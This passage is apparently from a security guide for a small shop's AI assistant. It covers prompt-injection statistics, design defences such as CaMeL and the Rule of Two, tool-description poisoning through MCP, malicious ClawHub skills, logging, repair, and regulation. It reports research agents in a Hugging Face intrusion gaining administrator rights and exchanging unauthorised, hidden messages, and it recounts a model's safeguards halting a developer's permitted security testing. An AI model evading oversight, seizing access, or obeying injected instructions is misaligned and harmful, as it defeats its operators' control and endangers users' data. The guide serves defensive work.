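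In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks were much harder to stop than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by OpenAI's automatic attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, and 2.94% and 3.32% of the time against two related models. OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than Sol.

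#### How a small rate grows

A success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

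Real attempts aren't independent, so repeating an attack helps less than its single-attempt success rate suggests. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 90% within a dozen tries, but the measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. In the older coding test on Fable 5.1, 200 independent attempts with a 2.05% success rate would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 18.

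Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and the average success rate doesn't show which ones are weak. Across the 18 scenarios that the attacker broke, the success rate was about 4.6% per attempt. Pellow should test its own inbox assistant, with its own tools and prompts, instead of relying on the average in a system card.

### Defences built into the design

Pellow can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the wording of an email can't override them, although the software can have flaws.

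#### Separating reading from acting

One design uses two models. A planner sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. For an email about a late delivery, the planner might write this plan:

1. Get the email.
2. Ask the reading model for the order number in it.
3. Look up that order.
4. Send its delivery details to the email's sender.

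An instruction hidden in the email can't add a fifth step, because it never reaches the planner. The attacker can still change the information passed between the steps. If the email contains another customer's order number, the plan will run as written and send that customer's details to the attacker.

#### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, closes this gap by attaching labels to data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that each label records where a value came from and who may read it. The planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate program runs the plan, stores each value with its label and checks a policy before every tool call.

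In the example, the order record would carry a label allowing only Pellow's staff and the customer who placed the order to read it. At step 4, the program would check the email's sender against that label and refuse to send the details. The check doesn't depend on anyone recognising the email as an attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The seven-point drop is modest on that test, but the average doesn't show which tasks a particular business would lose. The planner has to decide what to do before the email is read, so CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever this supplier asks".

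Somebody also has to write the policies, and a badly written policy may allow a leak or block legitimate work. The reading model can still return a false summary, which may mislead staff who read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a plan's data can go.

An ordinary sandbox is simpler than CaMeL but less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox lets an assistant send email, an injected instruction can still put confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow or block each email based on its contents and recipients.

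#### Denying one agent all three powers

Pellow may want a simpler rule. Meta's 2025 paper *Agents Rule of Two* lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of the following in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to change something or send information out. An agent can have all three if a person or another reliable check supervises it. The limit helps prevent data theft because an injection that steals data needs all three.

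Pellow could divide its work among several assistants:

| Assistant | Private data | Untrusted text | Outward action | What Pellow gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers general questions by email | No | Yes | Yes | Answers about a particular order |
| Drafts replies for staff to send | Yes | Yes | No | Replies when nobody is at work |
| Emails a weekly sales report to managers | Yes | No | Yes | Any use of customers' comments in the report |

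The assistant on Pellow's website reads a customer's messages, looks up that customer's orders and replies. This combination doesn't break the rule, because the orders aren't private from the person who placed them. That customer gains nothing by tricking the assistant into revealing them. The combination becomes dangerous if the assistant also reads text that other people wrote, such as product reviews.

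Pellow has to check more than the assistant's tools when it decides whether an assistant can send anything out. If the window that shows a draft reply loads images automatically, the second assistant in the table can send data out through the image requests, as Copilot could in EchoLeak.

#### Asking a person first

Many applications give an agent all three powers and ask the user to approve risky actions. This keeps the functions that the Rule of Two would remove, but it relies on people reading the approval requests. Suppose Pellow's inbox assistant asks before sending each of 200 replies a day, and one email in 10,000 is hostile. An employee would approve replies for about 50 working days before reaching a hostile email, and would probably have stopped reading the requests by then.

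Many users turn the prompts off, and they were off in most of the coding sessions that passed through the decoy routers described earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now defaults to "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks tool calls it classifies as dangerous. The filter doesn't depend on a user staying attentive, and auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in the browsing test. However, those attacks were written against an older model and were not adapted to the filter, and Nasr and colleagues found that kind of test misleading.

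Approval works better when Pellow saves it for rare and costly actions, such as a large refund. Ordinary code should copy the actual recipient and amount from the tool request into the approval prompt, because a description written by the model could contain the attacker's explanation of why the refund is normal.

### Tools that mislead the model

Pellow can use tools from other developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. Each developer runs a tool server, which gives the assistant a name and description for every tool. The application adds the descriptions to the model's input so that the model can choose between the tools. A dishonest developer can therefore put instructions in a description, and the model may follow them even if it never uses the tool.

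SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. A user connected an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp server and to another server that offered a "random fact of the day" tool. The second server gave its tool a harmless description, then changed the description after the user had approved the tool. The new description contained instructions for the assistant to use the WhatsApp tool differently and send the user's message history to the attacker's number.

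The user had approved WhatsApp and wanted the assistant to send messages, so a prompt saying it was about to send one would not have looked strange. The stolen messages also went out through a legitimate tool that the attacker did not control. Checking each tool separately would have missed the danger, because it came from having the attacker's tool and the legitimate one in the same conversation.

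An application can hash each tool's description when the user approves it and ask for approval again if the hash changes. That would have caught the switch, provided the user read the new text. It would not catch a server that keeps the same description but starts putting instructions in its results, which go into the same stream of text as the description. Pellow should therefore keep tools from unknown developers out of any session that can reach customers' data. It can also run a reviewed copy of a tool on its own server, so that the developer can't change it later.

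### Skills on ClawHub

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, has a marketplace for skills called ClawHub. Unit 42 warns that a skill has all of the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can use any files, passwords and logged-in accounts that the agent can reach.

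In February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. All but six of these belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They looked like useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, but told users to install something else first (The Hacker News, 2026). On a Mac, the supposed requirement was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, and the attacker didn't need to fool the model if the user followed the instructions.

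Counts of malicious skills soon diverged:

| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1–2 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | ClawHub after it had grown to more than 10,700 skills |
| Bitdefender, quoted by Unit 42 | About 17% | Skills it analysed from the first few weeks |
| VPNCentral | 1,184 | Packages linked to 12 accounts by 5 February |

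The number of malicious skills in Koi's audits more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 12% to about 8% because the marketplace grew faster. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that one account published 677 of the packages in its total, so the figures reflect a few very active attackers. Even the lowest share is far higher than the share malspark found on Hugging Face, although the two searches looked for different things.

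#### What the registries check

When the campaign began, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. According to Secure Blink, OpenClaw's creator responded to the audit by letting users report suspicious skills. Reports help only after someone has noticed a problem. Within days, OpenClaw also began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, and blocking those it classified as malicious.

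Scanning works well against attacks like ClawHavoc, which delivered a known program. It works less well on a skill with no malicious code, because an instruction to copy a file to a "backup" address may be harmless or an attack, depending on who owns the address. A skill can also send the user to an outside page that its author changes after the scan.

When the official registry for MCP servers opened in September 2025, it confirmed that publishers controlled the account or web domain in their server's name, and left scanning the software to the sites that store it. Checking control of the name makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but an attacker can still publish a malicious server under a name of their own.

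Pellow's allow-list for models could also cover skills and tool servers, specifying an exact version of each. The reviewer would have to read the plain-English instructions as carefully as the code.

### When ordinary code trusts the answer

An attacker who can influence a model's answer can also attack the software that receives it. Suppose Pellow's staff have a web page that shows a summary of each customer chat, and a customer gets the assistant to include web code in the summary. If the page inserts the summary unchanged, the browser of any employee who opens the page runs that code, which may be able to act with the employee's login. Pellow's developers wouldn't insert a customer's message this way, but they may trust the summary because their own assistant wrote it.

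The same mistake can occur wherever a program passes on a model's words:

| Where the answer goes | What an attacker may gain | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Code that runs in a reader's browser | Display the answer as plain text, or permit only simple formatting |
| A database query | Other customers' records, or changes to them | Fix the query in advance and let the model fill in only values |
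| A system command | Control of the server | Offer a few set actions and never run text from the model as a command |
| A link or image | Private data sent out inside an address | Don't load images automatically, and remove external addresses |
| A refund request | Money | Check the order, the customer and the amount in ordinary code |

Developers have used most of these controls for decades against hostile text from users. They work whether the model was tricked, made a mistake or came with a backdoor, because the receiving program treats every answer as untrusted. They are also much easier to test than a model's resistance to injection. A check in Pellow's refund code that rejects any amount above the price of the order will work however persuasive the email was.

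These controls miss an attack that stays within the rules, such as an undeserved refund for less than the limit. They also have to cover every format in which the same content can arrive. Microsoft removed external links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a second way of writing them. A safer program parses the answer, keeps only the elements it recognizes and builds the page from those. Pellow would lose the occasional table or picture in a reply, but a bicycle parts shop can probably do without them.

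## How are attacks noticed, and how are models repaired, replaced and retired?

A fraudulent refund just below Pellow's limit passes every check in the refund code. Pellow may discover the fraud only by reading its records, and it needs good ones to work out how the attacker did it.

### Records of an attack

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has her address, and Pellow suspects a hostile email to the inbox assistant. Its staff would need these records:

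| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version, with a file hash for Pellow's own model | Which model wrote the reply? |
| The full prompt, including retrieved emails and documents | Where did the instruction come from? |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Which orders did the assistant open, and what did it send? |
| The customer, employee and API key behind each request | Did someone use a stolen login? |
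| Changes to prompts, permissions and settings | Had Pellow changed something just before? |

A shared request number lets staff put the steps in order. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings. Pellow should send its logs to a separate system that the assistant's server can add to but not edit, because an intruder may try to erase them.

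According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's team also retrieved the attacking agents' logs in the July intrusion from an outside machine the agents had taken over, then matched the commands with Hugging Face's own logs. Stolen credentials later linked Hugging Face's investigation with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

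Evidence of an attack helps only if it reaches the investigators. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May. The leaders who handled a related server outage in early July did not know about the messages. Their team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

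### Privacy and retention

The longer Pellow keeps its logs, the more customer data a thief can steal. Pellow could delete the full text after 30 days and keep only the tool calls, identities and hashes for a year. A hash could confirm that a particular email was in the prompt if someone still had the email. But if Pellow discovered an attack after two months, it might never learn what the attacker wrote.

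API providers face the same conflict. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) points out that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's approach is to store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while still looking for misuse.

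According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic's misuse detection system entered public beta in November and can detect misuse spread across many requests. Customers investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). This protects their privacy, but a company without security staff may have nobody to investigate them.

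### Why behaviour is hard to repair

Developers fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty code and testing that the program now does the right thing. If a model gives out customers' addresses, developers have no faulty line to change, because the behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights, most of which also affect other behaviour.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose Pellow's assistant reveals an address in 2% of tests with a certain kind of email. Pellow changes the prompt and runs 50 more tests without a leak. If the change had done nothing, the chance of 50 clean results would still be

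0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Pellow would need 149 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to emails like those tested, and an attacker can rephrase the request.

Retraining can work against more phrasings of an attack but may also change the model's other behavior. As described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and training on insecure code can produce hostile answers to unrelated questions. The developer therefore has to rerun all the old tests as well as the new one.

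The table compares the main repairs. The times are rough estimates for a company like Pellow.

| Repair | Time needed | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours | The attack has a recognisable form | A rephrased attack gets through, or harmless messages don't |
| Changed prompt | Minutes | The model misunderstood its job | The model follows the attacker's instruction instead |
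| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes, if Pellow kept one | A recent change caused the flaw | Older flaws return |
| Retraining | Days to months | The developer has good examples of the right behaviour | The flaw survives, or other behaviour gets worse |

Prompts and surrounding software can greatly affect how a model behaves. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. That figure doesn't show how much the prompt contributed alone, and a rare behaviour can still occur when many agents work for a long time.

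A rollback has to revert the component that caused the problem. If an attacker has altered a help page, restoring the old model weights won't undo the change. The old model may also be easier to attack. This was probably true of the older Claude model that answered flagged requests in Anthropic's injection tests.

Pellow's best first step is often to remove a permission, such as the inbox assistant's access to orders, while it tests a proper repair.

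### Reporting flaws in models

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier that helps users check whether their version is affected. The Transformers flaw that bypassed the remote code flag, for example, is CVE-2026-4372. It is less clear when a flaw in an AI system should get one. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group has drafted a playbook that covers deserialisation flaws and prompt injection. The group found that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

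NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks. It sorts most CVEs proposed for models into three groups: flaws in the software around a model, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorisation. It would track supply-chain problems by other means and have application developers limit the effects of statistical behaviour.

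NVIDIA publishes models, so it benefits from a narrow definition, but the argument has some merit. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, which was a flaw in Copilot, whereas almost every language model memorises something and no update will stop that. The drawback of a narrow definition is that if a new model version is unusually easy to manipulate, companies that build on it have no CVE number to look up.

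Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends offering them for jailbreaks. The safeguards Anthropic described in May 2025 included a bounty focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many harmful requests, so a single rude or wrong answer would not qualify.

Companies also need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

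### More flaws than people can fix

AI now finds flaws in ordinary software faster than maintainers repair them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model to find such flaws. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the time the programme expanded in June.

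Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers:

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

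Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share has stayed the same while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too.

Some reports are also false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one GitHub repository. The invented flaws still reached the US government's official database. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), people who handle such reports described a sharp rise in their workload. Pellow can't investigate every new entry, so it should start with flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in software that outsiders can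 reach, such as its inference server.

### When a model refuses to help investigators

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the logs of the July intrusion using leading AI models through commercial APIs. The analysis required sending large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that these safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers.

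The team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. It has a commercial interest in open-weight models, but it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

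Providers refuse such requests because attackers can use the same help. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) notes that the skills needed to find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, though the company is trying to reduce how often they block secure coding by mistake.

Attackers can also avoid these refusals by using open-weight models. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers described as free of guardrails, and these models were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Refusals by hosted models are most useful when those models can do things that open-weight models can't.

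#### Access for approved defenders

OpenAI had announced a scheme for this problem in February, five months before the intrusion, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that approved defenders get fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, while the safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the scheme after the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

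Anthropic expanded its own scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, in October. The program has three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and is open to individuals. The other two are for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and the highest is reserved for work on critical systems such as power grids. Applicants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, which may be a problem for a company investigating stolen customer records.

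Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. The agents held administrator rights at Hugging Face for nearly 40 hours, so a company that applied during a similar attack might get a decision too late.

Legitimate users still run into the safeguards. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November to look for simple flaws in his own project. It found one that needed a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work, which he finished with an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems. This is one person's account, and he didn't say which Claude model he used.

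### Updates and withdrawals

A provider can replace the model behind an API without changing its name. Pellow's software would keep working, but the new model might refuse ordinary questions or follow injected instructions that the old one ignored. ETSI recommends that developers offer early access to new models, as well as versioned APIs, which let a customer keep using one version while testing the next.

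A model can behave differently under the same version name, because the provider may still change its filters or serving software. Pellow can run the same few hundred test questions every week and investigate any large change in the results. It also has to plan for the provider retiring the version.

Users sometimes lose access to a model without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

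Customers who depended on those models needed another model they had already tested with their own prompts and tools. A versioned API would not have helped them. If Pellow's API provider had to withdraw its model, Pellow could send the harder questions to its own open-weight model and accept worse answers for a while.

### Retirement and deletion

When Pellow retires its assistant, it has to find every copy of the fine-tuned weights, including any quantised versions and training checkpoints. Copies may be on backup disks, the private mirror and employees' computers. Pellow also has to delete the tickets and old logs, except any it is legally required to keep, and cancel the assistant's API keys. If it published a model, it should keep the publisher account so that nobody else can register the name.

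A copy of a model is easy to overlook. After the July intrusion, OpenAI shut down and locked away the family of research models responsible. OpenAI says it had reported that all work involving them stopped by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint in use on 29 July.

Pellow can make this easier by encrypting the weights from the start and keeping the key in one place. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. Unencrypted copies would remain readable, so Pellow still needs an inventory.

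None of this works on weights that other people have downloaded. A marketplace can remove its copy, but the developer can't delete files from strangers' computers or stop people from publishing altered versions. Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed.

#### Machine unlearning

A company may also want to remove particular information from a model and keep the rest. The reliable way is to train the model again without that information, which is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods adjust the existing weights to try to get a similar result, but the model may still store information that it no longer gives in its answers.

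In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several unlearning methods to models, then fine-tuned the models on some of the supposedly deleted facts. They tested the models on other deleted facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

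*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that an attacker may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without retraining the model. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and the rounding in quantisation can undo those changes. A volunteer who quantises a model to make it smaller could therefore restore deleted information by accident.

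Newer methods may resist both tests, but a developer would have to check. Pellow has a simpler option because it fine-tuned a public model on a fairly small set of tickets. If a customer asks Pellow to remove her letter, it can delete the letter and the fine-tuned weights, then fine-tune the public model again without the letter.

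## Which controls do standards and laws ask for, and of whom?

Whether Pellow must apply the controls described so far depends on where it does business, what its assistant does and what it has promised in contracts. Security standards are usually voluntary. A customer or insurer may require Pellow to follow one, but a regulator can't fine Pellow for ignoring it unless a law makes it compulsory.

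### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, became a European standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation, which suggests that following it doesn't automatically count as complying with EU law. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK planned to align its code of practice with the standard, and that a companion document for checking whether a company meets it was still in development.

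The standard spreads 13 principles over its five stages, from staff training to the disposal of data and models. Under these are 72 numbered provisions. By ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company that claims to meet the standard therefore has to do everything marked "shall" that applies to it. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Some of the recommendations are what make the requirements useful:

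| Required ("shall") | Only recommended ("should") |
|---|---|
| Log what users and the system do | Analyse the logs for signs of an attack |
| Test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Document where public training data came from | Record the address and date of each source |
| Provide security updates where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new model |

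A company could meet the first requirement by keeping logs that nobody reads.

#### Provisions that bear on models and APIs

A developer that offers an API has to apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of requests. The standard doesn't specify the limit, and ETSI's companion guide suggests "X requests per minute per user", leaving X to the provider. A provider could probably meet the requirement with a limit too high to have slowed the distillation campaigns against Claude. The guide also suggests watching for sudden bursts of repetitive queries. Companies like Pellow should also limit requests to their own chatbots, so that nobody uses a chatbot to attack the model behind it.

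The standard requires developers to publish hashes but does not require signatures. The guide advises the developer of an open model to post the hashes on its own website and code repository as well as on the model hub. If an intruder replaced both a file and its hash on a hub such as Hugging Face, the correct hash would still be on the developer's website and code repository.

Before using a released model, Pellow has to rerun its evaluations. For a chatbot built on someone else's API, the guide allows consulting an outside evaluation instead. This saves a small company a lot of work, but an outside evaluation can't show how the model behaves with Pellow's prompts and refund tool.

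If Pellow chooses a poorly documented model, it has to be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with its users. In the guide's example, a company finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub. The model raises fewer false alarms than its rivals, but it has no model card and its developer can't provide more details. The company scans the file for code that could run during loading, tests the model against hostile inputs and tries it first on low-risk cases. It also hires former members of the team that built the model to help with testing. Pellow could scan and test a volunteer's quantised model in the same way, but it probably couldn't hire the volunteer to help with testing.

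Developers also have to tell operators about threats they can't fix, and operators have to pass this on to users. For prompt injection, the API provider would tell Pellow that the model may follow hostile instructions, and Pellow would have to warn its customers. A related provision requires companies to manage the extra risk from features they don't need. If Pellow's model can read images but the assistant only handles text, the simplest way to do this is to turn image input off.

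When Pellow retires a system, it must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. The principle that requires this also covers a company that transfers a model or training data to someone else, but it doesn't mention abandoned publisher names.

#### The missing marketplace

ETSI names five groups of stakeholders:

- developers, who create or adapt models and systems
- system operators, who deploy and maintain them
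- data custodians, who control access to data and its integrity
- end-users
- affected entities, meaning people and technologies that AI systems affect only indirectly

Marketplaces are not on the list. Hugging Face would count as an operator when it runs models for visitors, and possibly as a data custodian for the datasets it hosts. Neither role includes its main business, which is hosting models that other people publish. No provision covers scanning uploads, verifying publishers or preventing the reuse of deleted accounts' names.

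The companion guide, which ETSI wrote for an earlier version of the standard, doesn't fill this gap. Its four scenarios cover a chatbot that uses an outside API, a company that retrains an open model, a provider that sells API access and a small organisation that releases an open model. In its supply-chain examples, a model hub is a place to find a model or post a hash and has no duties of its own.

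ETSI's definition of a developer includes individuals who adapt a model, so its standard applies to volunteers who quantise models. Under the standard, they should test each version and publish its hashes. But compliance is voluntary, and many of these volunteers are known only by a username.

### Other voluntary guides

RAND ranks controls by how much risk they might reduce, to help companies decide which to apply first. It uses threats listed by OWASP and by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group. Each control's score is a weighted sum. In its simplest form, the score is the total weight of the threats the control addresses.

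Suppose prompt injection has a weight of 5 and stolen keys a weight of 3. A control that addresses only prompt injection scores 5 and ranks above one that protects only keys. If a company that has just lost a key doubles the weight for stolen keys to 6, the order reverses. RAND says that risks differ between organisations and offers its ranking as a starting point.

For customer-facing products, RAND ranks input validation first, monitoring second and API key protection fourth. The ranking uses a weighted sum of threats, which doesn't measure how well a control works unless the weights account for it. Adaptive attacks usually got past the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, although input validation also includes simpler checks that are harder to bypass.

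The published tables don't fully explain the ranking either. For internal systems, RAND lists three threats that monitoring addresses, and the same three plus a fourth for input validation. It still ranks monitoring higher, so the ranking must also depend on something other than the listed threats. Some of the listed threats also overlap. One control addresses "Training Data Poisoning", "Data Poisoning Attack" and "Data Manipulation", so the sum may count nearly the same attack three times.

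Pellow could rank controls by its own likely losses instead. It should start with RAND's baseline controls, which include giving each application its own API token and only the access it needs.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the controls in its AI Controls Matrix by role. The roles are model providers, cloud service providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers and AI customers (Virtualization Review, 2026). Version 1.1, released in June 2026, adds a group of 13 controls that covers model integrity, the protection of weights and the security of running models. The package also includes a questionnaire, auditing guidelines and tables that match its controls to the EU AI Act and to NIST's guidance.

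The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells companies that build applications to focus their audits on integration, input and output checks, and user protection. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) focuses on training data, bias and model robustness. Both groups need an independent assessment at least once a year, which could be expensive for a company of Pellow's size.

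The matrix defines a model provider as one that develops, trains and distributes models. Pellow fine-tunes a model but doesn't distribute it, so under the matrix it is probably only an application provider, whereas ETSI would also call it a developer. If Pellow planned its audit only from the matrix's advice for application providers, it might overlook poisoned text in its own ticket archive.

NIST has two projects on AI security, both voluntary for private companies. Its Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks carried out with AI. NIST also proposed a set of control overlays in August 2025. An overlay takes controls from NIST's main catalogue, which US federal agencies have to use, and adapts them to a particular use, such as a generative assistant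 or a single AI agent. The overlays are closer to what Pellow needs, because its staff could start from a list of controls for assistants instead of interpreting a general framework.

### Binding law in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts its main cybersecurity duties on providers of high-risk systems and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers also need measures against data poisoning, tampered models, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure and to report serious incidents.

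The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on hardware and software products.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
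|---|---|---|
| Protect models with systemic risk and report serious incidents (AI Act) | Their providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 September 2026 |
| Secure high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring (AI Act) | Their providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the remaining product security requirements (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 December 2027 |
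| Secure high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (AI Act) | Their providers | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before these rules start to apply to them are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Pellow's assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, because it answers questions about bicycle parts and makes small refunds. If Pellow used the same model to choose between job applicants, Article 15 could apply. As an EU business, Pellow would still have to take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, though the EU doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level of understanding. EU data protection law also requires Pellow to secure the names and addresses in its tickets.

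#### Reporting and open-source hosts

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

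These duties might not have shortened the 81-day wait between the fix for the Transformers flaw and the flaw's public record, because they apply only if someone is already exploiting a flaw, and the reports go to the authorities. Pellow's website chat is probably outside the Act because it is a service, but an app that customers install could count as a product.

According to one of the Act's recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying a product on the EU market, so Hugging Face doesn't become responsible for the security of other people's models just by storing them. It could still have duties for software it develops itself, including Transformers. These would be lighter if it counted as an "open-source software steward", an organisation that supports open-source software without being its manufacturer. Which rules apply depends partly on whether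 the company supplies the software commercially.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but it doesn't give them a general duty to monitor what they store. Hugging Face has to handle a report about a malicious model, but the Act doesn't require the scans it runs on every upload.

### Binding law in the United States

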